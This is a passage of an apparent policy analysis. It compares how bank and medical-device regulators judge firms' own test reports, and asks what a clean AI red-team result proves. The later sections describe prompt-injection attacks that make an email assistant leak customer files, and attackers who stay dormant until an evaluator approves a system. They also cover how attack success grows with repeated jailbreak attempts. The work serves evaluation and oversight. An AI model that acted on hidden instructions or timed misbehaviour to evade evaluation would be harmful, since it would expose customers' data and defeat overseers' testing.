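The agencies kept effective challenge but redefined it. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), it now requires expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to bring about change. The agencies removed incentives from the definition and cut the advice on validators' pay. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still lists conflicts between development and validation groups as something for banks to manage. It says the quality of validation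 depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure".

There is a good argument for judging validation more by its rigor than by its structural independence. A bank can set up a separate validation department that approves everything, and SR 11-7 had already said that independence was not an end in itself. The drawback is that rigor is harder to check. A supervisor can check structure fairly easily by asking who reports to whom, but judging rigor means reading the validator's work closely and knowing enough to notice what is missing.

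Banks also have more freedom over how much checking to do. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, while the new guidance lets the timing depend on the model and its use. If a bank decides a model is immaterial, it may only need to list the model and monitor its performance and use.

The larger change is probably in enforcement. Neither text was a binding regulation, but the new one states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". If a supervisor finds a trading desk validating its own model, that departure from the guidance is no longer grounds for criticism by itself. The agencies can still act if poor model management breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice, but that is harder to prove before anything has gone wrong.

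SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applications, but not a bank's version of the insurer's email assistant, which the agencies expect the bank's general risk management to cover. It therefore leaves out the models for which testing methods are least settled.

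Banks may soon use the excluded systems for more than correspondence. According to an OCC report cited in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), banks may consider using generative and agentic AI for material financial decisions. The OCC also warned in the report about data poisoning and about validation methods that are still developing. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice accompanying the new guidance, the OCC said that it and its partners planned a public request for information on banks' use of AI. By June, regulators were also questioning banks about it in private, according to The Daily Record (2026).

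### Models that the bank buys

When a bank buys a model, it has to decide how far to trust the seller's development tests. Both versions of the guidance make the bank responsible for validation. SR 11-7 was more specific and called for banks to require evidence from the seller about the model's design, intended use, test results and limitations, and then to validate their own use of the model.

If a model's seller kept the code secret, SR 11-7 advised banks to rely more on changing the inputs, comparing the outputs with those of another model and tracking the model's results on their own customers. The 2026 text keeps this principle and allows either the bank or an outside party to validate the model.

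If a bank bought the insurer's email assistant and followed the same approach, it would take the developer's "0 successes in 1,000 attempts" as a starting point. It would then run attacks using its own customer records, email system and staff permissions. A buyer has a stronger reason than the seller to look for failures, because it must answer to the customers whose data leaks. But a buyer with only ordinary access can't easily tell whether the developer patched the assistant against those same 1,000 emails. It also has less reason to look hard for failures once it has signed a contract and announced the launch.

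### Britain and the euro area

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations for banks' models in a 2023 statement, SS1/23. The statement took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. It covers these banks' models generally, not only those used for capital, and one of its five principles is independent validation.

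Under SS1/23, a bank should make a named senior manager accountable for its whole system of model risk management. This gives that manager a reason to question a weak test before approving it. Like the American guidance, SS1/23 is not binding, but it contains no promise to withhold criticism and no general exclusion for generative AI.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, checks some models before banks can use them. Under EU law, a bank needs permission to calculate its capital requirements with its own model and to make material changes to that model. ECB inspectors examine the model's documentation and data and the bank's own validation. The ECB can refuse permission, attach conditions or require more capital until the bank fixes a problem. It revised its guide to these models in July 2025, adding material on machine learning.

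American rules require prior approval for some capital models too. Both the American and European approval systems exclude most of a bank's other models, including almost any chatbot. Supervisors concentrate on capital models because an error in one can leave the whole bank short of money, and because inspecting a model takes months of specialist work.

### Checking a model against the market

Validation and approval both involve judgement, and a bank may know how to make a weak model look sound. Back-testing compares a model's past estimates with what then happened, so the bank has less opportunity to disguise the model's weaknesses. The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards countries write into national law.

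Each trading day, the bank's model produces a value-at-risk estimate, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. If the estimate is €10 million and the bank loses €12 million, that day counts as an exception. A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions.

Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, the supervisor counts the exceptions over 12 months and places the model in a green, yellow (called "amber" in the current text) or red zone. The supervisor then multiplies the capital requirement from the bank's model by a number that rises with the exceptions. The multiplier is 1.50 for up to four exceptions (green), climbs from 1.70 at five to 1.92 at nine (yellow), and is 2.00 for ten or more (red). Roughly, a bank whose model gives a figure of €100 million would need €150 million of capital in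 the green zone and €200 million in the red zone. In the red zone, the supervisor may also ban the model.

The zones have to allow for luck. If exceptions occur independently, the number in a year follows a binomial distribution, as does the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities used to calculate the following table.

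| Share of days on which losses really stay within the estimate | Green (0–4 exceptions) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, as the bank claims | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that fails twice as often as the bank claims has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. If daily results follow a bell curve, a model that covers 97% of days gives loss estimates about a fifth too low, and it would still land in the green zone about one year in eight.

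The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision uses three zones and a gradual penalty because no single cut-off would catch most bad models without also punishing many good ones. *Application guidance*, an older version of this scheme, used a multiplier that rose from 3 to 4. Under that version, the supervisor should normally raise the multiplier for a bank in the yellow zone unless the bank can show that its model is fundamentally sound. An AI regulator could apply the same rule to test results that are worrying but inconclusive.

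The bank runs the model and counts the exceptions itself, so the Committee has closed some obvious loopholes. The bank must count exceptions against both its actual results and the results it would have had if it had kept the previous day's positions, and the higher count applies. The bank must leave out fees, because steady fee income could hide trading losses. If the estimate or the day's result is missing, that day counts as an exception, and the bank must explain every exception in writing. If regulators likewise counted each missing test run as a successful attack, an AI developer would gain little from selective reporting.

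Back-testing is much weaker for rare events. Suppose a bank claimed that losses would exceed its estimate on only one day in 1,000. An accurate model would have a 78% chance of no exceptions in a year, and a model that failed twice as often would have a 61% chance, so a year without exceptions would be weak evidence that the model is accurate. Exceptions can also come in clusters when markets change suddenly, which breaks the assumption that they are independent.

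AI misuse can also be harder to detect than a trading loss. A trading loss normally shows up in the bank's figures within a day, but an insurer may never learn that someone has tricked its AI assistant into revealing a customer's file.

### When the supervisor runs its own model

Each year, the Federal Reserve tests how large banks would cope with a severe recession. It invents the recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and financial markets. It then takes detailed data from each bank and estimates how the bank would perform, using its own models rather than the bank's (Federal Reserve, *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology*, 2026).

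If a bank's capital fell in the test from 13% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for how risky they are) to 10%, the Fed would require a buffer of at least three percentage points above the ordinary minimum. The bank can reduce that buffer only by changing its business or the data it submits, and supervisors can check the data. Building a model that predicts smaller losses wouldn't change the requirement.

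Banks complained for years that they couldn't see how the Fed reached its numbers. Hintze (2026) traces the current reforms to a 2024 lawsuit in which the plaintiffs argued that opaque models made capital requirements volatile and sometimes unjust. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for public comment on the models and on the scenarios for the 2026 test. It proposed to publish the models' equations, variables and assumptions, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported the reforms but said she was disappointed that the Fed had acted only once a lawsuit became inevitable.

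Publishing the Fed's models can help expose their errors, because a bank that has to hold billions more in capital has a strong incentive to look for them. But a bank that knows the equations can also work out which loans are riskier than the model estimates and make more of them. Its results would improve while its real risk stayed the same or grew. An AI developer could likewise improve its results by patching a model against a known set of attacks.

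The proposed timetable would reduce one form of this problem. Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency* reports that the Fed proposed to publish draft scenarios by 15 October and to test banks' positions as they stood on 30 September. A bank would then see the scenarios too late to rearrange its loans for that year's test. But the models change less from year to year than the scenarios do, so a bank could still adapt to them over time.

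The Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing buffers in place until 2027 while it considered the comments. It ran the 2026 test mostly with the previous year's models. In June, Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since the Fed reformed the system in 2020. That result could come from stronger banks or from an easier test, just as a clean red-team report could come from a safer model or from weaker attacks.

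The Fed's board approved the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will invite comment every year on the scenarios and important changes to the models. From 2028, it will also average each bank's results over two years. If a bank's capital fell by three percentage points in one year's test and five in the next, its buffer would be based on a fall of four. The Fed expects its changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much affecting their overall level.

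Michael Barr cast the only vote against the changes and warned that they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The article also reports a different criticism from Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets. Appel would stop using the test to set capital and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

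Appel's distinction is useful for adversarial testing in general. When a test result determines how much capital a firm must hold, the firm can fairly demand to know the rules in advance. But a search for unknown weaknesses works better if the firm doesn't know what to expect. A regulator that wants to do both will probably need to run two tests and publish the methods for the one that carries a penalty.

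### A regulated attack on a live bank

The nearest thing in finance to AI red teaming is threat-led penetration testing under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Unlike stress tests and back-testing, these tests involve an opponent. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. In a threat-led test, the testers copy the methods of criminals or hostile states that might attack the firm. DORA's version draws on TIBER-EU, a testing framework that the ECB published in 2018.

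Authorities choose which firms must take part, based mainly on how much a failure would damage the financial system and how exposed the firm is to cyberattack. The European Commission's detailed rules, adopted in 2025, cover systemically important banks, clearing houses and some large insurers, among others. The authority can excuse a firm or add one. A chosen firm must normally undergo a test at least every three years, but the authority can change the frequency.

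The testers attack the live systems behind several or all of the bank's critical or important functions, such as payments. The bank proposes the exact scope and the authority has to validate it, so the bank can't limit the test to one well-protected server. A small control team inside the bank manages the exercise and keeps it secret from the staff who defend the systems. If they knew about it, they would be unusually alert, and the test would show little about how well they normally detect and respond to attacks.

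When a test covers part of a critical function that an outside supplier runs, the firm must make sure the supplier takes part. A large insurer might therefore have to include the email assistant's developer, but only if the assistant supported a critical or important function. The insurer would remain responsible for the test.

DORA allows a firm to use internal testers only if the authority approves them and checks that the firm has enough resources and has avoided conflicts of interest. A firm that uses its own testers must hire external ones for every third test. The large banks that the ECB supervises directly must use external testers every time. All external testers need suitable expertise and professional insurance, among other things. But the firm still selects and pays them, so they have a reason to please it to get hired again.

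Even when a bank uses its own employees to carry out the test attack, it must get the threat intelligence from an outside provider. The provider studies who might attack the bank and how, and proposes scenarios for the testers to follow. A bank therefore can't choose to be tested against a weak attacker as easily as an AI developer can, because developers write their own scenarios under the EU's Code of Practice.

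The active attack must last at least 12 weeks, three times the Code's 20 business days, so a team of four would put in about 12 person-months instead of four. The period should be longer for broader tests and more complex firms. The rules also require experienced testers but set no minimum spending, so two banks could both comply with attacks of very different strength.

When testers get stuck, the control team can give them what the rules call a "leg-up", such as a password or access to an internal network, so that they can test the defences further inside. A real attacker might have a year to find another way in. A report that the testers never got in would be much less informative if they had spent ten of the 12 weeks on the first defence. AI developers do something similar when they give evaluators a model with some of its safeguards removed.

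The authority assigns test managers who follow the exercise from the planning stage, but it doesn't carry out the attack itself. The attack can begin only after the test managers and the control team have approved the plan. The testers report progress to the test managers at least weekly, so the authority learns about obstacles and changes of direction while the test is under way.

After the attack, the testers write a report and the defenders write their own account of what they noticed and how they responded. The two groups then go through the attack together, which can reveal that an alarm went off and nobody acted on it. The firm sends the authority a summary of the findings, a plan for fixing the weaknesses and documents showing that it followed the rules.

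The authority then issues an attestation, a formal statement that the firm carried out the test as DORA requires. Authorities in other EU countries can rely on it instead of ordering the test again. A bank can receive an attestation even if the attackers reached its payment system, as long as the test followed the rules and the bank has a plan to fix what they found.

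## How medical device regulators treat manufacturers' test reports

Medical device makers arrange most of their own tests, much as banks do, but in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reads the results before most of the riskier devices can go on sale. The manufacturer sends the FDA a file that describes the device, the tests and the results. FDA reviewers look for gaps in the file and ask questions, normally without testing the device themselves. They can keep the device off the market if the answers don't satisfy them.

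In the EU, a notified body does a similar job, but the manufacturer chooses and pays it. American manufacturers also pay fees to the FDA, but they can't choose a different regulator. For some lower-risk devices, they may hire an accredited outside reviewer to read the file first, though the FDA still makes the final decision.

### Clearance and approval

Most moderate-risk devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. For example, the maker of a new insulin pump might compare it with an older pump and submit tests showing that the new features don't make it less safe or effective.

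Approval is the stricter route, used mainly for the riskiest devices, such as replacement heart valves. The manufacturer has to provide evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective in its own right, which usually means clinical trials. Another route, called De Novo, is for new types of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate.

Comparison with an older product is an awkward way to judge security, because attackers may have learned new techniques since the older product went on sale. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's guidance for manufacturers, gives the example of hospital nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed to stop a recently discovered threat. The FDA may ask for more test data. If the data are inadequate, it would probably refuse clearance, even if the older product (the "predicate") lacked the same encryption.

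### What laboratory rules and accreditation vouch for

A reviewer who works from a file needs some reason to believe its results. For some tests, the rules on good laboratory practice, which date from 1978, provide one. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the rules cover nonclinical laboratory studies that support applications to the FDA, including those for medical devices. These studies mostly test safety on animals, cells or other living material, such as whether a pump's adhesive irritates skin.

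The rules require each study to have a written protocol and a named director. A quality assurance unit must monitor the study, and its staff may work for the same company but must be entirely separate from the people running the study. The laboratory must archive the raw data and the final report. IntuitionLabs, a software company that publishes a guide to the rules, notes that the FDA can inspect a laboratory and disqualify it. If a laboratory ran the adhesive test three times and reported only the best result, an inspector should be able to find the other two in the archive.

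An attack on a pump's wireless link involves no living material, so these rules don't apply to it. The FDA's general quality management rules still require manufacturers to keep records of how they checked a design, but not to have a separate unit oversee each attack test.

The FDA also accredits laboratories for certain tests, through a voluntary programme called the Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA). A private accreditation body first checks the laboratory against an international standard for competence and extra FDA specifications. If the FDA then accepts the laboratory's application, manufacturers can submit a summary of the laboratory's results with a declaration that the device meets the relevant standard. The FDA says on its page *Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA)* that it will have confidence in the laboratory's methods and doesn't intend to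 ask for more information about them.

The FDA's *Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) Annual Report Calendar Year 2025* lists 102 accredited laboratories. That year, the FDA received 136 submissions with summaries from these laboratories, up from 82 in 2024, and asked for the complete test report only once. This saves time, but it means reviewers usually rely on the accreditation instead of reading the full report.

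Accreditation shows that a laboratory can carry out a particular test by a particular method. It doesn't show that the device is safe, or that the manufacturer chose the right tests. Under the FDA's current guidance on the scheme, the manufacturer still has to select suitable standards and explain how the results support its application. By law, the agency must accept an accredited laboratory's results as evidence that a device meets a standard, unless it finds a reason not to. But *The Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) Program* (2024), the FDA's draft update to the guidance, makes clear that the scheme doesn't change the rules for deciding whether the device can go on sale.

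Accreditation doesn't make a laboratory independent either. The FDA's *Testing Laboratories* states that manufacturers' in-house laboratories can apply for accreditation. The laboratory should develop the test plan with the manufacturer, and it sends its report to the manufacturer, which passes the laboratory's summary on to the FDA. The agency won't discuss a report with the laboratory without consulting the manufacturer. If a laboratory thinks a pump maker has left an important alarm off its list of essential functions, it should raise this with the company. If they still disagree, the laboratory decides whether to mention the disagreement in its summary.

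The FDA has three levels of audit for these laboratories. It can read the accreditation body's latest assessment, send someone to observe the next one, or carry out its own audit. By the end of 2025 it had reported four laboratory audits. Two led it to withdraw accreditation, and the other two were unresolved. In some withdrawals, the FDA had concerns about the integrity of the data. These four audits are a poor guide to the failure rate among all 102 laboratories, because the agency chooses audits partly by risk, but they show that accreditation bodies didn't catch every serious problem.

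The scheme covers electrical safety and biocompatibility (whether materials harm the body), but not cybersecurity. Extending it to cybersecurity would be harder than adding another laboratory method, because two competent hackers may find completely different vulnerabilities in the same pump, whereas competent laboratories testing the same plastic on the same kind of cells should get similar results. Accreditation could confirm that a security firm employs skilled people and keeps good records, but it would not ensure that a manufacturer hired the firm for long enough to test the device thoroughly.

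### The law behind the cybersecurity guidance

The FDA issued its current cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) classes it as a "Level 2" revision, which is for minor policy changes and technical clarifications. The revision was mainly meant to match the guidance to new quality management rules that had taken effect the day before.

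The guidance isn't binding, and the FDA explains that "should" means recommended but not required. The legal duties come from section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect on 29 March 2023, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page. Section 524B applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets "can connect" broadly. Bluetooth is enough, and so is a USB port that only a repair technician uses, because someone could connect the device through it even if the manufacturer didn't intend that.

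The maker of a cyber device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the device goes on sale, including a way for outsiders to report them. It must also list the device's software components, so that hospitals can tell whether a newly discovered flaw in a shared component affects them. Finally, it must maintain processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and release regular updates, with faster ones for critical flaws. Failing to maintain these processes or release these updates is a prohibited act under federal law, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the guidance.

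None of these duties mentions a penetration test, but section 524B also requires manufacturers to submit whatever information the FDA demands to check compliance, and the guidance describes what the agency expects. A manufacturer can legally try to prove its device secure in another way, but it would have to persuade a reviewer who is used to seeing penetration test reports. If that delayed the review by several months, the delay could cost the manufacturer more than the test.

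### What security tests the FDA expects

The FDA recommends four kinds of security testing. For an insulin pump, the manufacturer would first show that it had built in each planned security feature, such as a check that every dose command comes from the patient's phone. It would then test whether those features stop the attacks in its threat model, a description of who might attack the device and how. If the model includes someone recording a dose command and replaying it later, the file should contain evidence that the pump rejects the replay.

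Vulnerability testing is a broader search for weaknesses. It includes fuzz testing, in which software sends the pump large numbers of malformed messages to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. Testers also scan for known flaws, examine the code for built-in passwords, and check whether several minor weaknesses add up to a serious one. The manufacturer should provide details of its tools, which may include their versions and settings, because a scanner with its most thorough checks switched off can produce a clean report in minutes.

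Finally, the manufacturer should submit a penetration test report that states five things:

- how independent the testers were and what technical expertise they had;
- the scope of the test;
- how long it lasted;
- which methods the testers used;
- the results, findings and observations.

The independence entry should list who the testers were and how separate they were from the device's designers. The FDA accepts testing by a manufacturer's own staff but says that "in some cases" a third party may be necessary, without specifying which cases. A manufacturer with a separate internal security team could reasonably conclude that the team is independent enough, and the reviewer could disagree.

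If an outside firm did the test, the manufacturer should submit the firm's original report, although the law doesn't specifically require it. A company that wrote its own summary could turn "we took control of the pump in two days" into "testers identified one issue, since resolved". The original report is harder to soften, but security firms often show clients a draft, and a client can argue over the wording and severity of a finding before the firm issues the final version.

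The manufacturer should also send its own assessment of every finding and give reasons for any it hasn't fixed. If it has postponed a fix, it should state in the file when the update will come and whether devices sold in the meantime will get it.

The FDA also asks a company for any evidence it has of how it handled earlier flaws. This includes the share of known vulnerabilities it has patched, how long each patch took, and how long the patch then took to reach devices in use. Like the back-testing of a bank's model, these figures depend partly on what happened outside the test. If a company took 14 months to patch its last pump, the reviewer has good reason to ask about its plans for the next one.

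### Disclosing an attack budget without setting one

These recommendations cover much of the attack budget because the FDA asks about the testers' skill, time and methods. They go further than Annex IV of the EU AI Act, which doesn't cover the testers' skill.

The FDA asks manufacturers to disclose their attack budgets, but its testing recommendations set no minimum duration, number of testers or number of attempts. One pump maker could run attacks for three days and another for eight weeks, and both could submit complete reports. The EU's rules for threat-led tests of banks do set a minimum.

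Regulators have good reasons not to set a minimum amount of security testing for medical devices, which range from thermometers to surgical robots. Any single figure would be excessive for some devices and far too low for others. Manufacturers might also treat the minimum as the normal amount, and security firms would presumably sell testing packages of exactly that length. The FDA instead says that the work and documentation should increase with the security risk.

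The drawback is that each reviewer has to decide how much testing is enough. One reviewer who sees "three days" might ask for a longer test, while another might accept it. A manufacturer that wants to save money can therefore submit a short test and see whether the reviewer accepts it. The FDA could reduce this problem without setting a universal minimum by publishing typical test durations for a few common types of device. A company whose test was much shorter than usual would then expect to have to explain why.

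Even full disclosure of the five items leaves some ambiguity. A duration of "ten days" could mean that one person worked for ten days or that five people did, which is five times the effort. The testers' level of access isn't a separate item, although a good description of the methods would cover it. The University of Minnesota's *The Center for Medical Device Cybersecurity and its Members Uncover Industry Needs* reports on a forum where participants distinguished "white box", "gray box" and "black box" tests. In general, white-box testers can study a product's inner workings, such as its source code, gray-box testers get partial information, and black-box testers start with about as much as an outsider. Ten days of failed black-box attacks are weaker evidence of security than ten days of failed white-box attacks, because the black-box team may have spent most of its time working out how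 the pump communicates.

An industry guide may make the reports easier to compare. In June 2026 the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a partnership of manufacturers, US government agencies and others, published *Validating Medical Device Cybersecurity Through Penetration Testing*. It covers how to define a test's scope, choose a qualified and independent testing firm, run the test, decide what to do about the findings, and report them to regulators and customers. According to MDIC, the industry had previously relied on testing firms that used different methods, which left little basis for comparison.

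FDA cybersecurity staff helped to write the guide, so manufacturers will probably see it as a clue to what reviewers want, but it carries a disclaimer that it is not FDA guidance and creates no enforceable requirements. Security leaders from device manufacturers also helped to write it. They have practical experience of these tests, but their companies will have to pay for them. Because of this financial interest, the FDA should form its own view of how long a test should last. It shouldn't dismiss the guide, though, since regulators rarely know enough to write such a document alone.

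### How the EU checks devices

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices mostly declare their own compliance. Manufacturers of riskier devices need a certificate from a notified body. As under the AI Act, a manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once. It must also disclose whether it has withdrawn an application from another, which makes it harder to abandon a strict assessor quietly.

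The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system and reviews its technical files. It reviews the file for every device in the highest-risk class but only a sample in the middle classes, so the file for one insulin pump may represent those of several similar pumps. The notified body can demand more evidence, and it must either carry out adequate tests itself or ask the manufacturer to do so. It can therefore rely largely on the manufacturer's tests, as the FDA does.

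EU law also requires manufacturers to take account of information security when they develop software. EU guidance mentions penetration testing as one way to check security, but the Regulation doesn't specify how long such a test should last.

After issuing a certificate, the notified body normally audits the manufacturer at least once a year. It must also visit unannounced at least once every five years, a practice the EU strengthened after the breast implant scandal. During these unannounced visits, it tests samples from the production line to see whether they match the technical file. It can also take samples from the market.

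Unannounced visits and sampling can catch a manufacturer that shows assessors one product and sells another. They are much less useful for detecting a weak attack test, because if every pump has the same undiscovered flaw as the one documented in the file, the samples will match the file.

The visits may become less common. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the device rules after manufacturers had complained for years about cost and delay. Certificates would no longer expire after a maximum of five years, and notified bodies would instead review them periodically. Routine audits could be less frequent, and notified bodies would make unannounced visits only when they had a specific reason. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on the changes before they become law.

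The possibility of an unannounced visit is most useful against manufacturers whose paperwork looks fine, because a manufacturer that is deceiving its notified body will take care not to look suspicious. Limiting these visits to suspicious cases would remove that possibility, although it would save money and many routine visits probably find nothing serious.

### An insulin pump with a phone app

Suppose a company wants US clearance for an insulin pump that patients control from a phone app over Bluetooth. The app can trigger a dose, and the company sends software updates to the pump over the internet. A typical submission might include the following tests.

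| What needs testing | Who might test it | What the file shows | What a reviewer still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adhesive and tubing | An outside laboratory with FDA accreditation | A summary of standard biocompatibility tests | Whether the full data contain anything odd, unless the FDA asks for them |
| Electrical safety and alarms | The company's own accredited laboratory | Results for each part of the standard | Whether the laboratory privately disagreed with the company about which functions are essential |
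| Pump software and app | The company's engineers | Results of code analysis and fuzz testing, with details of the tools | Whether more time or different inputs would have exposed a flaw |
| Resistance to a skilled attacker | A security firm that the company hired | The firm's original report | Whether a longer or better attack would have succeeded |

Suppose the security firm reports that two experienced testers, with partial information about the design, spent ten working days on the pump and app. They found three minor problems but could not make the pump deliver a dose. That is about one person-month of work, a twelfth of what a team of four would spend on the shortest simulated attack that EU rules allow for testing a bank.

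The reviewer can check the scope of the test against the company's threat model. A flaw in the Medtronic MiniMed 600 series of insulin pumps, which the FDA warned patients about in 2022, shows why this is worth doing. Someone nearby could gain access while the pump was being paired with another part of the system and make it deliver too much or too little insulin. The FDA knew of no patient harmed by such an attack.

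If the company in the example had given its testers a pump and phone that were already paired, they might never have tried an attack during pairing. The reviewer would learn this from a precise report and could ask for another test. If the report merely listed "Bluetooth communication" as in scope, the reviewer might wrongly assume that the testers had covered pairing.

The reviewer also can't easily tell whether this was the first firm the company hired. An earlier firm might have taken control of the pump in a week and lost the contract. The FDA recommends submitting all security test reports, and a company seeking clearance must state that, to the best of its knowledge, it has left out no material fact, so hiding the earlier report would be risky. But nobody has to register a penetration test before it begins, so the reviewer couldn't tell from the file that a report was missing.

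Another uncertainty is how long the results will stay relevant, since the report describes the version that the testers attacked and the company may update the app every few weeks. If the company needs a new clearance because it has changed the pump's encryption or added a new type of connection, the FDA expects full security documentation again. Many smaller updates need no new submission. For these, the FDA recommends further security testing at regular intervals, such as once a year, but the company arranges the tests.

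If the company also sold the pump in Europe, its notified body could take a pump from the production line and compare it with the file. It might find that the factory had left open a connection for engineers that was closed on the pumps the security firm attacked. The FDA can also inspect factories, but its reviewers wouldn't normally learn about the open connection from the file.

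## What a clean report proves when the developer chose the budget

The developer of the insurer's email assistant reported "0 successes in 1,000 attempts". Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications.

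The rule comes from the probability that every attempt fails, which is (1 − *p*)^*n* if each of *n* attempts succeeds with probability *p*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability is 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. For 1,000 attempts, the bound is 0.3%. If criminals later sent the assistant a million emails of the same kind, about 3,000 could succeed without contradicting the report.

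A report of 0 successes is good evidence against common failures but weaker evidence against rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of such prompts would produce a clean result on all 520 only 0.5% of the time. A model with a rate of 0.1% would do so 59% of the time.

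### Where the bound stops applying

The 0.3% limit covers only attacks like those in the test. An assistant that leaks files whenever the hidden instructions are in Welsh would pass if none of the 1,000 emails was in Welsh. Kaur points out that a clean test puts no limit on failures in use unless there is reason to think the attacks in use will resemble those in the test. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found clear differences. This shows only that these prompts don't look like ordinary use. They may look more like real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

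The attempts also have to be independent. If the developer wrote 40 email templates and made 25 versions of each, an assistant that resists one version will probably resist the other 24. Even if results within each template are only weakly correlated, at 0.1, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4. The 1,000 emails then count as roughly 294 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%.

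The correction reduces the number of trials more when the attackers are skilled. An expert who sends 100 probes, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial by Kaur's count, because the probes form a single campaign. One failed campaign gives an upper bound of 95% on the success rate, so a regulator would need several campaigns by different people to get a useful bound from the rule of three.

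A clean report is also less reassuring when an attacker can retry. At a success rate of 0.3% per attempt, an attacker who can try 1,000 times to get the same customer's file has a 95% chance of getting it, and one who learns from each failure may do better.

What a clean report proves also depends on whether a failed attempt sets the attacker back. Suppose stealing a customer's file takes four steps: getting the assistant to obey a hidden instruction, finding the file, copying it into a draft and sending it. The developer tests each step ten times, and every attempt fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what such results prove. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, they show with 97.5% confidence that an attacker with up to 169 attempts has at most a 1% chance of completing all four steps. If the attacker keeps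 the steps already completed, the same results support that claim for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that real attackers never have a better chance at any step than the testers had, which the developer can't establish by counting failed attempts in its own tests.

A patient attacker can defeat even a very long test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) considers an attacker who already has access to a system, does nothing until the evaluator approves it, and then attacks. During the test, the system behaves exactly as it would without the attacker, so no statistical method can detect the attacker from the results. Making the test longer only delays the attack. In Singh's trials with AI agents doing simulated banking tasks, this strategy caused about two additional security violations for every four tasks after approval.

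### How success grows with the number of attempts

If a developer tests many targets with several attempts each, a regulator may be able to estimate what a more persistent attacker would achieve. Researchers who measured the effect of repeated jailbreak attempts found that the results for several models fit a simple formula:

−ln(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*)

ASR is the attack success rate, *N* is the number of attempts on each target, and ln is the natural logarithm. Researchers estimate the positive constants *a* and *b* from the data for each model and type of attack. A larger *a* means the attacks start from a lower success rate, and a larger *b* means extra attempts raise that rate faster.

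Suppose *b* is 0.4 and attackers succeed on 5% of targets with 100 attempts each. The left side of the formula is then −ln(0.05), or 3.00, and 100^(−0.4) is 0.158, so *a* is about 18.9. With 10,000 attempts, *N*^(−*b*) falls to 0.0251, the right side is 0.475, and the success rate is e^(−0.475), or about 62%. A developer who stopped at 100 attempts could accurately report that the assistant protected 95% of customers' files, although an attacker who made 10,000 attempts on each file would get most of them.

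The formula describes the average over many targets. For a single target with a fixed chance of success per attempt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks much faster, by the same factor with each attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this gap to differences in difficulty between targets. Some fall within a few attempts, while others have such a small chance per attempt that they survive thousands and hold down the average success rate. If all the targets in the example were equally hard, the success rate at 10,000 attempts would be 99.4% instead of 62%.

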